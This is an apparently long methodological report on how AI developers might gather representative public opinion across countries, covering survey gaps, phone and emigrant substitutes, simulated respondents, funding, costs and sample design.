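Postponing a survey in one country means that its answers come from a different time than those from other countries. A year's delay may not matter for attitudes that change slowly, but it can matter a great deal for questions about AI. If a developer had asked about chatbots in one country in mid-2022 and postponed the survey in another until mid-2023, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have fallen between the two surveys. The difference in answers might then reflect the date more than the country.

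A postponement can also turn into a cancellation. In February 2025, Afrobarometer's *AB update* (2025) still listed Ethiopia and Niger as upcoming, but the round ended that September without a national survey in either. A developer can set a final date for each country in advance, after which it should report the country as missing instead of "planned".

### Switching to the phone

The pandemic was the largest test of replacing visits with phone calls. Gallup switched to phone-only surveys in 2020 and still used phones for part of its 2021 work, including the Global Findex, a World Bank survey of how people save, borrow and make payments. The 2021 Findex covered almost 128,000 people in 123 economies. Its appendix, *Survey Methodology*, reports that interviewers in 67 of these economies worked by phone, after face-to-face surveys in 2017.

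Gallup considered population size, phone ownership, infection rates and whether phone fieldwork was feasible when deciding where to switch to phone interviews. It postponed the work to 2022 in 17 economies that had taken part before, because too few people owned mobile phones or surveying was restricted. Mexico and Vietnam were among them because it was difficult to get a representative sample by phone. Even a company that runs phone surveys around the world could not use them in every country, so a developer should not assume that phone interviews will fill the remaining gaps.

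Afrobarometer uses phone surveys to supplement its in-person surveys. Jallov and colleagues count 17 phone surveys among the tenth round's 60 surveys. Most of the phone surveys Afrobarometer ran in 2024 were on specific topics. According to Afrobarometer (2026), one covered young people in three countries, another covered misinformation and digital security in seven, and a third followed South African voters before and after an election. These surveys did not replace the missing national surveys in Sudan, Ethiopia and Niger.

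Phone surveys are fast. In late 2025 Afrobarometer surveyed Zimbabweans about presidential term limits by calling random numbers, with a target of 1,200 people, and finished in 12 days. But its staff told the evaluators that phone samples are less representative and phone interviews less detailed. Phone surveys suit short, structured questions. A developer could ask by phone whether a chatbot should ever give medical advice, but it would be hard to read out four long responses and ask someone to rank them.

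Afrobarometer has been building a bank of respondents' phone numbers since October 2020. These numbers could be especially useful if a country later becomes too dangerous to visit. Suppose 1,200 people took part in the last survey before a war, 70% gave a number, and 40% of those answer a call two years later. That would give 336 interviews, with a margin of error of about ±5 points before allowing for clustering or weights.

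If a government has banned a survey, conducting it by phone could put people at risk. The authorities may be able to see who received calls, and the survey's local partners still have to live there. A developer should not use phone or online surveys to get around the ban unless local researchers, who would bear much of the risk, judge it safe.

### How far off could the national figure be?

If a survey leaves people out, simple arithmetic shows how much they could change the result. Let w be the share of the population that the survey misses, and p the share of the people it covers who agree with a statement. Nobody knows how many of the missing people agree, but it must be between none and all of them. The national figure therefore lies between these limits:

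lowest = (1 − w) × p

highest = (1 − w) × p + w

Gallup's Chad survey missed 20% of people, in the east of the country. If 50% of those covered agree with a statement, national agreement could be anywhere from 0.8 × 50% = 40%, if none of the missing people agree, to 40% + 20% = 60%, if all of them do. That uncertainty of ±10 points is more than twice Gallup's published margin of error of ±4.6 points, which covers only random sampling error among the people it could have interviewed. Allowing for both widens the range to about 36% to 64%.

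As with user-only samples, extra interviews would reduce the margin of error but not the uncertainty about people the survey didn't cover. The table compares the two for several of Gallup's 2005–2006 surveys, assuming that 50% of the people covered agree.

| Survey | Share of people left out | Uncertainty from the exclusion | Published margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 3% | ±1.5 | ±3.1 |
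| Georgia | 7% | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |
| Moldova | 13% | ±6.5 | ±3.4 |
| Chad | 20% | ±10 | ±4.6 |
| Madagascar | 35% | ±17.5 | ±3.5 |
| Cuba | about 67% | about ±33 | ±3.2 |

In a survey of about 1,000 people, excluding more than about 7% of the population can matter more than the sampling error. Georgia is roughly at that threshold. Below it, the exclusion is a minor problem for the national figure, though nobody in the excluded area had a say.

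A developer often only needs to know whether most people favour something. A national majority is certain if the share of the population covered by the survey, multiplied by the level of support among those people, is above 50%. In Chad this requires 62.5% support among the people covered, and in Madagascar about 77%. In Cuba no result could have shown a national majority, because the two cities surveyed held only a third of the population.

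These limits are deliberately pessimistic, since it is unlikely that everyone in eastern Chad agrees with a statement, or that nobody does. If the missing people differ from the rest by at most 20 points, the range narrows to between 46% and 54%. It is difficult to justify a figure such as 20 points, but an analyst could base it on a survey of the same area before the war, or on the largest difference between any two regions in the current survey. The figure should be larger for questions about security or the government, on which people in a war zone are likely to have unusual views, than for a question about how formal a chatbot should sound.

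The same calculation applies to people whom a phone survey cannot reach. Venezuela was one of the countries that switched to phone interviews for the Global Findex, but only 69% of its adults had a mobile phone in 2019. If none of the others could be reached by landline, a phone survey there would miss 31% of adults, and the uncertainty would be ±15.5 points, larger than in Chad. The calculation also applies to whole continents. The countries planned for Afrobarometer's eleventh round have almost 80% of Africa's people, so even perfect surveys in all of them would leave a figure for the continent uncertain by at least ±10 points.

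### Estimating a missing country from its neighbours

If such a wide range is unhelpful, an analyst might fill the gap with an estimate based on neighbouring countries. Okello and colleagues publish enough figures to test this approach. In the tenth round, people chose between the statement that they should be free to join any organisation and the statement that the government should be able to ban organisations that go against its policies.

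Niger is not among the 38 countries, but four of its neighbours are. Support for the freedom to join was 41% in Nigeria, 45% in Mali, 78% in Chad and 80% in Benin. The average is 61%, but all four countries are more than 15 points away from it, and Niger could resemble either the lower pair or the higher pair.

To test the method, an analyst can pretend that a surveyed country is missing, estimate it from the surveyed countries on its borders and compare the estimate with the real result. On the mainland, 28 countries have at least two surveyed neighbours. The neighbours' average misses the real figure by about 15 points on average. It works well for Namibia (63% estimated, 62% actual) and badly for others:

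| Country treated as missing | Average of surveyed neighbours | Actual result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 63% | 62% | 1 |
| Zimbabwe | 65% | 70% | 5 |
| Ghana | 79% | 68% | 11 |
| Senegal | 57% | 78% | 21 |
| Malawi | 49% | 83% | 34 |
| Tanzania | 63% | 29% | 34 |

Using the 38-country average of 64% for all 28 countries gives an average error of about 13 points, so an analyst would have done slightly better on this question by ignoring geography. Neighbours may be more alike on other subjects, and a statistical model that also used each country's income, religions and history might do better than a plain average. Any such model should pass the same test before a developer relies on it.

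A very small survey would probably be better than either method. A simple random sample of 50 people typically misses the true figure by about 6 percentage points. A phone sample of that size would have other errors as well, but a developer with a little money to spend on a missing country would probably learn more from 50 interviews there than from thousands in a neighboring country.

### Asking emigrants

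People who have left a country can speak about it from experience, and interviewers can reach them safely. They can help researchers learn which problems people at home face and check whether a translated question makes sense. They are much less useful as a sample of the people who stayed. Someone who fled a government probably thinks worse of it than those who remained, and someone who moved for a job in a richer country may use AI every day when few people at home do.

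Existing surveys also contain too few emigrants to be useful. Afrobarometer interviews only citizens, so its South African sample excludes Zimbabweans living there. In a Gallup sample of 1,000, a group making up 2% of a country's adults has about 20 members, with a margin of error of about ±22 points. A developer would need a separate survey of emigrants.

A developer that surveys emigrants because it cannot survey their home country could test this method in a country that is still open. For example, it could ask Ghanaians in Ghana and Ghanaians abroad the same questions and compare their answers. If the two groups differ by 20 points on a question, the answers of Sudanese people abroad are a poor guide to what people in Sudan think about it. If they differ by three points, the developer has some reason to use the emigrants' answers, though exiles from a war may still be less typical of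 their country than emigrants from a country at peace.

### Asking a language model to play the citizens

An AI developer could also ask a language model to answer the survey questions as a resident of the missing country would. This is the most tempting of the three methods because it costs almost nothing and produces an answer for every country.

In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested a language model on questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. By default its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they told the model to consider a country's perspective, its answers moved closer to those of people in that country, but they could also reflect harmful stereotypes. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's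 speakers.

In a 2024 study, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as Americans from a large election survey. The average answers were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little from person to person. Small changes to the prompt's wording changed the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later. The study covered the United States, which probably has more published opinion data for a model to learn from than any other country.

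Much stronger models have replaced the ones in these tests and may well perform better. The main difficulty remains that nobody can check a model's answers for a country that has no survey. Good results elsewhere are only weak evidence, because the countries that pollsters cannot enter are often those where the press is censored and few people write freely online. A model has probably learned less about these countries and may have learned the government's version.

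Even a test in surveyed countries can mislead, because the published results may have been in the model's training data. For a fair test, a developer could record its model's predictions for Afrobarometer's eleventh round before the results appear, then compare them with the interviews. On the question about organisations, the model's error would first have to be smaller than the 13-point error from using the continental average for every country.

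Simulating respondents also creates a conflict of interest when the questions concern AI. If a developer uses its own model to simulate the citizens of Niger, and the model answers that they want chatbots to behave much as it already does, nobody can tell whether the answer reflects Nigeriens' views or the model's own tendencies. Simulated answers can help a developer draft questions or guess which countries are worth the expense of a difficult survey. But no person gave these answers, so they are not value input, and a developer should not include them in a count of participants or countries.

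### A list of exclusions that a developer could publish

Gallup and Afrobarometer both record what they leave out. Gallup's list is easier to use because it has a column for exclusions beside each country's sample size and margin of error, often with a reason and the share of the population. A developer could copy this format and add a few fields:

| Field | What to record | Example from the survey programs |
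|---|---|---|
| Place or group | The area, or the people left out within it | Eastern Chad; non-Arab adults in Saudi Arabia |
| Share of the target population | A percentage, with its source | About 20%; nearly half |
| Reason | Danger, refusal, no local team, remoteness, language, or product not offered | Conflict on the border with Sudan |
| What the developer did instead | Left out, replaced, surveyed in part, postponed or phoned | Burkina Faso surveyed but kept out of the averages |
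| Questions not asked | The wording, and why | Freedom to join political organisations in Eswatini |
| Effect on the result | The lowest and highest possible figures | 40% to 60% in Chad if half of those covered agree |
| Next review | A date | Algeria, Burundi and Egypt under watch for a possible return |

Disputed territories need a row showing which country's sample includes them, so that a survey doesn't count their residents twice or leave them out. Gallup, for example, lists East Jerusalem in its sample for the Palestinian Territories, not the one for Israel.

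The list should also name the countries where the developer does not offer its product. Survey programs have no such category, and it can be the largest gap. Mainland China has about a sixth of the world's people, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot there. If a developer surveys only the countries it serves, China's absence alone makes any global figure uncertain by about ±8 percentage points.

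A developer could reasonably argue that people who cannot use its product have less claim to decide how it behaves on questions of style and convenience. That argument is weaker for questions about what an AI system may say about a country or its people, because users elsewhere will read the answers and act on them. The developer may also enter the market later, with rules that nobody there helped make. Where surveying a country is impractical, the list should at least distinguish places the company has chosen not to serve from places where the government blocks it, because the company can change only its own decision.

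The review date matters because access can improve or worsen. In 2006 Gallup interviewed 1,000 people each in Niger and Burkina Faso and recorded no excluded areas. It had to leave out a fifth of Chad's population that year, but Chad first joined Afrobarometer's surveys in the tenth round.

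## What a global survey costs and who pays

War and censorship explain many of the gaps in survey coverage, but a country can also be missing because nobody pays for the interviews. The four programs get their money from different sources, which affects which countries they reach and who decides what to ask.

### Four ways of paying

National investigators in the World Values Survey raise the money for fieldwork. In return, they see the new data from every country before the public does and can add up to 40 questions of their own. The common questionnaire has more than 200 questions, so an investigator's own questions make up at most about a sixth of the interview. Universities, companies, media organisations and charities can all apply, and the investigator doesn't have to live in the country being surveyed.

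Coverage therefore depends on whether somebody finds a sponsor. In January 2025, a year into the eighth wave, teams in Chile, Germany, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Mongolia, Peru and Singapore were still looking for funding. Germany and Singapore are rich, so a country's wealth doesn't guarantee a sponsor. A foreign sponsor can also fund a survey, as a Swedish research foundation did for South Africa through the University of Gothenburg.

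Sponsors also affect how much detail a survey can provide. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports that extra sponsors in 2022 paid for larger samples in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so that researchers could analyse each nation separately. These sponsors included two government departments, the Cabinet Office and the Northern Ireland Office. The institute hoped to do the same in 2026 but was still inviting sponsors.

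Gallup depends on clients who buy its data or pay for extra questions. A client that wants worldwide figures needs data from small and poor countries as well as large markets, which probably helps explain why Gallup surveys so many countries. The survey will not cover a subject unless Gallup is interested in it or someone is willing to pay for it.

Pew's staff are paid mainly by a charitable trust, so they don't need a client for each question and can more easily repeat a question for decades. But a single budget has to cover everything, and Pew's spring 2026 survey covers 37 countries, about a quarter as many as Gallup covers. Pew's choice of countries probably also reflects what its largely American audience wants to know.

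Afrobarometer has up to 22 donors, including aid agencies, foundations and international organisations. Its secretariat raises the money and pays the national partners, so it can work in countries where no local sponsor would fund a survey. Jallov and colleagues report that about 60% of the questionnaire stays the same from round to round. The rest covers new issues and national priorities, and the partners consult people in their countries about these.

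Donors have a more direct influence on Afrobarometer's additional surveys. In December 2025 the Danish Embassy in Uganda paid for a national survey on democracy and governance there, with a target of 2,400 people. The Gates Foundation helped pay for the phone surveys of the tenth round. Afrobarometer also ran a survey in Nigeria under a partnership with the Mastercard Foundation. A country that interests several donors can therefore be surveyed several times in a few years, while a neighbouring country gets only the regular survey.

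| | World Values Survey | Gallup World Poll | Pew | Afrobarometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Sponsors found by each national team | Clients | Mainly one charitable trust | Up to 22 donors |
| What decides coverage | Whether a team finds a sponsor | What clients will pay for, and access | Staff choice within one budget | Donor money, permits and safety |
| Who sets the questions | The program, plus up to 40 per country from the national team | Gallup and its clients | Pew's staff | The network, with about 40% of the questionnaire open to change |
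| Main financial risk | A country drops out of a wave | Clients lose interest | The trust changes its priorities | Several donors cut at once |

Under the World Values Survey's arrangement, the sponsor gets something of its own but cannot alter the questions that make countries comparable, which is especially useful for a developer.

### What the published figures show

Few organisations publish what their surveys cost, and the published figures cover different expenses. The table converts Swedish kronor at 11 to the dollar, the approximate rate that Jallov and colleagues used.

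| Survey or grant | Date | Amount | What it paid for | Cost per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, South Africa | Grant 2022, fieldwork 2024 | 2.88 million kronor (about $262,000) | 4,000 face-to-face interviews in seven languages, the dataset and a launch event | About $66 |
| World Values Survey, Britain | 2026 wave | £1 million | The whole project, including staff | Not public |
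| Afrobarometer, survey work only | 2024 | About $5.9 million | 28 national surveys, other surveys and related work | Up to about $177 |
| Afrobarometer, all spending | 2024 | $8.6 million | Surveys, analysis, training and publicity | Up to about $256 |
| Sweden's grant to Afrobarometer | 2023–2025 | 66 million kronor (about $6 million) | Any of Afrobarometer's work | Does not apply |
| Gallup and Pew | | Not public | | Not public |

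The South African figure is the whole grant Alexander reports divided by the number of interviews. It is probably somewhat low, because the grant may not have paid for all the time a Stellenbosch University researcher spent on the project. The sample was about three times the size of most national samples in the program, which spread the fixed costs of translation and programming over more people.

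In 2024, 69% of Afrobarometer's spending went to survey work. Divided among 28 national surveys, that is about $212,000 per country, or $177 for each of 1,200 respondents. The true cost per interview was lower, because some samples were larger and the same money also paid for phone surveys. Afrobarometer's interviews probably still cost more than the South African ones, because it trains new partners and sends teams into countries with poor roads, while Ipsos, a large company already working in South Africa, conducted the interviews there.

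Britain's £1 million for the World Values Survey would come to £333 per interview if it paid for 3,000 interviews and nothing else, but the actual cost per interview can't be calculated because the Policy Institute at King's gives no sample size. The money comes from the Economic and Social Research Council, which had never before included the survey in its regular data investments. The council is part of UKRI, the British government's research funding body. In its call for applications, UKRI asked bidders to justify their survey costs and choose a fieldwork company by open tender. It also asked them to commit to the World Values Survey's rules, so a national sponsor could not save money by ignoring them.

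The biggest gap is that no published comparison covers the cost of phone and face-to-face interviews in the same country. Sweden's aid agency wanted to know whether phone surveys would be cost-effective for Afrobarometer, but the evaluators it hired had no mandate to analyse the costs in depth. Their interviewees called phone surveys cheap but gave no figure. A developer will therefore need its own quotes, with the cost of reaching an area separate from the cost of each interview, to decide how to spread the interviews.

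### When donors leave

In 2025 the United States ended most of its aid for democracy and human rights abroad. The Global Democracy Coalition counts more than 1,600 terminated grants worth over $14 billion, almost 70% of all American awards in this field. Afrobarometer's secretariat estimated its loss at 10–15% of its total budget. Based on 2024 spending, that is $0.9 million to $1.3 million, about the cost of survey work in four to six countries.

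Afrobarometer still completed its tenth round. It replaced some events with webinars, grouped trips together and made its videos and graphics in-house. But its accounts show a deficit of $545,202 in 2025, after one of $445,520 in 2024. Its accumulated surplus at the end of 2025 was about $4.5 million, roughly half a year's spending at the 2024 level.

Sweden's support had become more important by then. Afrobarometer had asked Sweden for 160 million kronor over five years, or 32 million a year, and received 66 million over three, or 22 million a year. Sweden, one of the program's 22 donors, provided 33% of its external funding in 2025. The evaluators cautiously estimated that this share would be 16% in 2026, although they did not know how much Sweden planned to give.

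Having many donors also creates work. At the end of 2024, Afrobarometer had to produce 22 annual reports for them and one technical report of its own. The separate audits were especially demanding and disrupted the finance team's routine work. Sweden accepts a single consolidated report and lets Afrobarometer decide how to spend the grant. It has tried to persuade other donors to pay into a common fund on similar terms, but none had agreed by late 2025.

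Afrobarometer is now building two reserves: a resiliency fund that should eventually cover a full year of work, and an endowment large enough to fund the network from its interest. If Afrobarometer spends $8.6 million a year and the endowment earns 4% after inflation, it would need about $215 million, or 25 times its yearly spending. That seems a distant goal for an organisation running a deficit, though it would be a modest gift from a large technology company.

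### The cheapest number of interviews per area

Adding prices to the design effect from clustering, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, shows how many interviews (m) to do in each area.

Let a be the cost of reaching an area, which includes travel, local permission and the supervisor's time there. Let b be the cost of each interview once the team has arrived. Each interview then costs a/m + b, and the price of the same information as one interview from a simple random sample is:

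cost per effective interview = (a/m + b) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Multiplying this out gives one part that falls as m grows, a(1 − ρ)/m, and one that rises, bρm. The rest does not depend on m. The total is lowest where the falling and rising parts are equal, which gives the cheapest cluster size:

m = √((a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose, for illustration, that reaching an area costs $200, an interview costs $20 and ρ is 0.1. Then m = √(10 × 9), or about 9.5. The table shows how cluster size affects a survey of 1,200 people.

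| Interviews per area | Areas | Total cost | Effective sample size | Cost per effective interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | $84,000 | 923 | $91.00 |
| 8 | 150 | $54,000 | 706 | $76.50 |
| 10 | 120 | $48,000 | 632 | $76.00 |
| 12 | 100 | $44,000 | 571 | $77.00 |
| 20 | 60 | $36,000 | 414 | $87.00 |

For 1,200 interviews, the design with 20 interviews per area costs a third less than the one with eight, so a contractor who quotes a price for that number may well offer it. But it provides much less information. To match the effective sample of 706 from the design with eight, it would need about 2,050 interviews and cost about $61,400, which is $7,400 more.

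The cost per effective interview varies by no more than a dollar between 8 and 12 interviews per area, so a team can choose whichever number in that range fits into a working day. Afrobarometer and Gallup usually interview 8 to 10 people per area.

The best number of interviews per area also depends on the country and the question. If reaching each area costs $800, as it might in a desert region, the formula gives 19 interviews. If neighbours are more alike, with a ρ of 0.2, it gives about six, and at a ρ of 0.02 it gives about 22. Afrobarometer's choice of only four interviews per area in South Africa makes sense if travel there is relatively cheap and neighbours are very alike. A questionnaire with many topics has many values of ρ, so designers have to compromise, preferably on a size that suits the questions they care about most.

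Interviews would take longer than usual if a developer asked people to read and compare chatbot answers. If each interview costs $40 instead of $20, the best cluster size falls from 9.5 to about 6.7. Travel then makes up a smaller share of the total cost, so visiting more places is worthwhile.

### Other ways to save money

Phone interviews avoid travel costs and don't need to be clustered by area. In the example, face-to-face interviewing with eight interviews per area costs $76.50 per effective interview, so phone interviews that need the same weighting are better value if they cost less than that. But Gallup's phone interviews are only half as long as its visits, so for a long questionnaire the developer would need two phone interviews for each visit, and each would have to cost less than about $38. The saving is therefore largest for short questionnaires. Phone surveys also exclude people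 without phones and can't include questions that require reading.

Sharing a questionnaire spreads the cost of the visit among several sponsors. If each visit costs $25 for travel and $20 for a 100-question interview, a fair share for ten questions is $4.50 per person, or $5,400 for 1,200 people. If the developer sent its own interviewers to ask only those ten questions, and each interview cost $5, the survey would cost $30 per person with travel, or $36,000. A developer that shares a questionnaire gives up control over the fieldwork dates and over what people hear just before its questions. A respondent who has just spent 20 minutes answering questions about corruption may be more suspicious of a question about AI in government offices.

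Programs can also alternate topics between rounds. According to Afrobarometer's *Annual report 2025*, odd-numbered rounds, starting with the eleventh, will have more questions on special topics, and even-numbered rounds will have more on governance and the economy. This shortens the interview and should improve the answers, since people tire during long interviews. But a round takes about two years, so a special topic might come back only every four years. A developer could instead ask each half of its sample about a different topic in the same year. For a simple random sample of 1,200, the margin of error on each topic would grow from ±2.8 to ±4.0 percentage points.

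Smaller samples cost less, and the loss of precision is often tolerable. In *Using Representative Opinion Surveys in the African Peer Review Mechanism Process*, Mattes (2008) argues that researchers seldom need to know whether 18% or 22% of people contacted their member of parliament last year, as long as they know it was about one in five. A statistics office has to be more precise, because it matters to policy whether unemployment is 40% or 41%. Mattes lists a sampling error of ±1 point for 4,800 interviews, but the formula for a simple random sample gives ±1.4. Doubling the sample from 2,400 to 4,800 therefore improves precision even less than his figures suggest.

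He recommends at least 1,200 interviews for a national survey. A developer that only wants to know whether most people or hardly anyone holds an opinion could interview 600, but would learn little about smaller groups. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would supply about 60 respondents, with a margin of error of almost ±13 points even without clustering.

Running a survey less often also lowers its annual cost. A $54,000 survey costs $10,800 a year if the program repeats it every five years. But analysts then cannot tell when a change happened between surveys. If support for AI in schools fell by 15 points over those five years, it may have fallen steadily, or it may have dropped within weeks of one scandal and perhaps partly recovered since. Some businesses told Afrobarometer's evaluators that even its intervals of two to three years are too long for them. AI products change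 faster than most things these programs measure, so surveying less often seems the wrong way for an AI developer to save money.

A survey can also save money by not listing every household in each area. Mattes calls a full list the international gold standard but accepts a cheaper "silver standard", in which supervisors strictly monitor a random walk. If listing added $100 per area, the design with 150 areas would cost $69,000 instead of $54,000, or 28% more. Bauer's simulations of random routes left some households with no chance of selection, which suggests that listing can be worth the extra money. A sensible compromise is to list households in a random tenth of the areas and check whether the walks there would have produced a different mix of people.

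The most drastic way to save money is to skip random selection and let people volunteer. Mattes gives the example of South Africa consulting its citizens for an African review of how countries are governed. In an early 2006 survey, only 6% had heard of the process, 3% had attended a public meeting and 2% had filled in a questionnaire. Those who took part were better educated and more active in trade unions and civic groups than other South Africans. He concludes that such exercises are almost certain to give a biased picture of opinion, even though they let people raise subjects that questionnaire designers hadn't thought of.

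### A developer that can pay alone

At published prices of $66 to $177 per interview, a developer would have to spend roughly $8 million to $21 million on 1,200 face-to-face interviews in each of 100 countries. Random samples in countries like Britain may cost more, and phone interviews elsewhere would cost less. Adding a few questions to a shared survey would cost a small fraction of this.

The largest AI developers could afford such a survey without any partners. They would not have to write 22 reports, wait for a national team to find a sponsor, or abandon a country because a donor government changed. They could also pay for surveys in the countries that survey programs most often miss for lack of money.

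An AI company that paid for a survey about how AI systems should behave would have a stake in the answers. It could word questions so that its current policy sounds reasonable, leave out a subject such as liability for harm, or publish only the results it likes. Even if it did none of this, sceptical readers would have no way to know. Afrobarometer avoids funding from the national governments whose performance its questions cover for a similar reason, the risk of political interference.

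A developer could argue that it gains nothing from misleading itself. This is a good argument when the results only guide its own design decisions, since a product team wants to know what people dislike. It is much weaker when the company uses the results in public, for example to tell a parliament that most people support its approach to regulation. Anthropic published its own survey of Americans, which asked about regulation, and could easily use the results for both purposes.

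Sharing the cost with other AI companies would make it harder for one company to promote its own product, but no harder for the industry to avoid an awkward question. Afrobarometer's donors include aid agencies, foundations and international organisations with different interests, while several AI developers would probably dislike some of the same rules. A pooled fund would therefore need contributors from outside the industry, such as research councils or consumer organisations, with enough votes to block a decision.

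Control over the money matters as much as the number of funders. If a developer pays one year at a time, the survey organisation has a reason not to upset it. A commitment of several years reduces that pressure, especially if the developer cannot withdraw over a result it dislikes. Sweden's grant to Afrobarometer came close to this, since it ran for three years and was not tied to a particular topic. But Sweden kept some control, because it paid in instalments and had to approve a work plan and budget every year.

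Afrobarometer's national partners brief the government on the main findings before each public launch, but the government has no say over what they publish. A developer could similarly have the right to see results a week early, which would give it time to prepare a response. A contract signed before fieldwork could fix the publication date and require the release of every question and the anonymised answers.

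One drawback of this independence is that an outside committee may prefer broad questions that academics can use for decades, when the developer needs to know how a chatbot should respond to a teenager asking about diets. Dividing the questionnaire, as the World Values Survey does, is a reasonable way to handle this conflict. The committee could control the common questions, and the developer could add a fixed number of its own, published under its name. The developer should also pay for the common questions, even though it doesn't control them, because people outside the company are most likely to trust those results.

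## Buying questions, copying designs or reusing data for AI value input

A developer that wants the general public's views can add questions to an existing survey, commission its own survey of a random sample, or reuse data other organisations have collected. Adding questions and reusing data cost less, but the developer has little or no say over the questions. It can ask about particular chatbot answers only in its own survey.

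### Putting questions into an existing survey

Gallup is running the largest test of this approach so far. With Microsoft as a partner, it added questions about AI to the 2026 World Poll in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe how Gallup first tested the wording on 48 AI users and non-users in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In cognitive interviews, local interviewers asked them to answer draft questions, then explain how they understood the questions and reached their answers.

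Gallup first drafted an abstract definition of AI, that it lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped them. When interviewers asked what AI meant, people mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and business software. Some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Gallup's final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools chosen for each country. Because people in different countries now hear different examples, gaps between their answers may partly come from the examples. Gallup plans to check for this in the 2026 data.

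Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants gave thoughtful answers but would not choose one. An Indian participant described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant had few personal worries but was concerned about people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

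The results suggest this was the right decision. Gallup published figures for the first 37 countries in September 2026, in Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026). Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that, on average, 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. The two figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have had both kinds of feelings, which an either-or question would have hidden.

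Only people who have heard of AI can usefully answer questions about it, so Gallup asks about awareness first and skips the rest of the module for those who haven't. This greatly reduces the sample in some countries. The table combines figures from Cave, Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) and Prothom Alo's *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report. The margins of error assume a simple random sample of 1,000, so the real margins are wider.

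| Country | Have heard of AI | Have used it | Margin of error on attitudes to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 68% | ±3.1 |
| Singapore | 96% | 79% | ±3.2 |
| Brazil | 81% | 40% | ±3.4 |
| Bangladesh | 36% | 10% | ±5.2 |
| Malawi | 12% | 3% | ±8.9 |

In Malawi, about 120 people out of 1,000 could answer, and only about 30 had ever used AI. Anyone who quotes such results should check whether a percentage refers to all adults or only to those who have heard of AI. If 60% of the people in Bangladesh who have heard of AI expected it to help their country, that would be about 21% of all adults there. News reports can also get the figures wrong. Cave reports that 36% of Americans see AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica gives 36% as the share who answered negatively. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, il paradosso dell'Occidente preoccupato* matches Cave, but a developer should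 use Gallup's own data.

Many of the non-users in the test interviews gave reasoned answers. One in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Lau and Nugroho find this encouraging but want to see how well non-users understand the questions in the full survey before drawing conclusions. That caution seems right, since only some of the 48 participants were non-users.

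The module covers awareness, use, feelings, expected effects and trust. Developers can't learn from the answers whether a chatbot should discuss medication doses with a stranger. The process is also slow. Gallup tested the questions in late 2025 and, according to Crónica, will publish the results for all 140 countries in January 2027.

Pew's questions about AI are similarly broad. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The medians were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. A single question takes less time than Gallup's series, but someone who is slightly worried and slightly excited gives the same answer as someone who feels both strongly. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, and only 22% of Greeks trusted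 their own country to do it well. In 2026 Pew asked about jobs in 37 countries, and in 34 of them the most common expectation was that AI would reduce the number of jobs, according to Rediff's *Who Fears AI Most?* (2026).

A developer cannot easily buy space in Pew's questionnaire, but it can ask Pew's published questions in its own survey and compare the answers with Pew's, at almost no cost.

The World Values Survey takes question proposals from outsiders. *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*, a call published by the International Political Science Association, sets out the terms for the eighth wave. About 150 items stayed the same, which left room for 100 to 120 new ones on four or five topics. The survey's executive committee advised applicants to propose 10 to 15 questions, or 18 to 25 on a complex topic, and counted every statement in a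 list as a question. Applicants had to have tested their questions in earlier surveys. The questions had to make sense in every country, apply to nearly all adults and work both in interviews and on self-completed forms.

These rules exclude much of what a developer would like to ask. For example, a question about how a chatbot should phrase a refusal does not apply to most adults in Malawi. Timing is also a problem, because the deadline was 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some national teams may still be interviewing in 2028. Few questions about AI written in 2022 would still be worth asking then. The committee's list of preferred themes didn't include AI, although it also accepted proposals on other themes. A developer would do better to sponsor a national team and use some of the questions the program leaves to each country.

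One advantage of buying questions in a shared survey is that the same respondents also answer questions about their income, schooling and confidence in institutions. A developer could see whether people who distrust AI also distrust their government, without asking about government. Five to ten questions, repeated every year, seem a good way to track broad attitudes, including those of people who don't use AI.

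### Commissioning a sample in 15 countries

For questions about specific behaviour, a developer needs its own questionnaire and therefore its own sample. Suppose it wants a national figure for each of 15 countries, with a margin of error of ±4 percentage points. The calculation is:

1. Effective sample per country: 0.25 × (1.96/0.04)² = 600
2. Design effect from clustering, with eight interviews per area and ρ = 0.05: 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35
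3. Design effect from unequal weights: 1.26
4. Combined design effect: 1.35 × 1.26 = 1.7
5. Interviews per country: 600 × 1.7 = 1,020, in about 128 areas
6. Interviews in total: 1,020 × 15 = 15,300

The plan depends on several assumptions, and some are optimistic. The next table changes one at a time and keeps the 1,020 interviews.

| Assumption in the plan | What could happen instead | Effective sample | Margin of error |
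|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours are slightly alike (ρ = 0.05) | They are twice as alike (ρ = 0.10) | 476 | ±4.5 |
| Weights add a factor of 1.26 | They add 1.5 | 504 | ±4.4 |
| Interviewers visit homes in clusters | They phone people, without clusters | 810 | ±3.4 |
| Everyone can answer | Only 36% have heard of AI, as in Bangladesh | 215 | ±6.7 |

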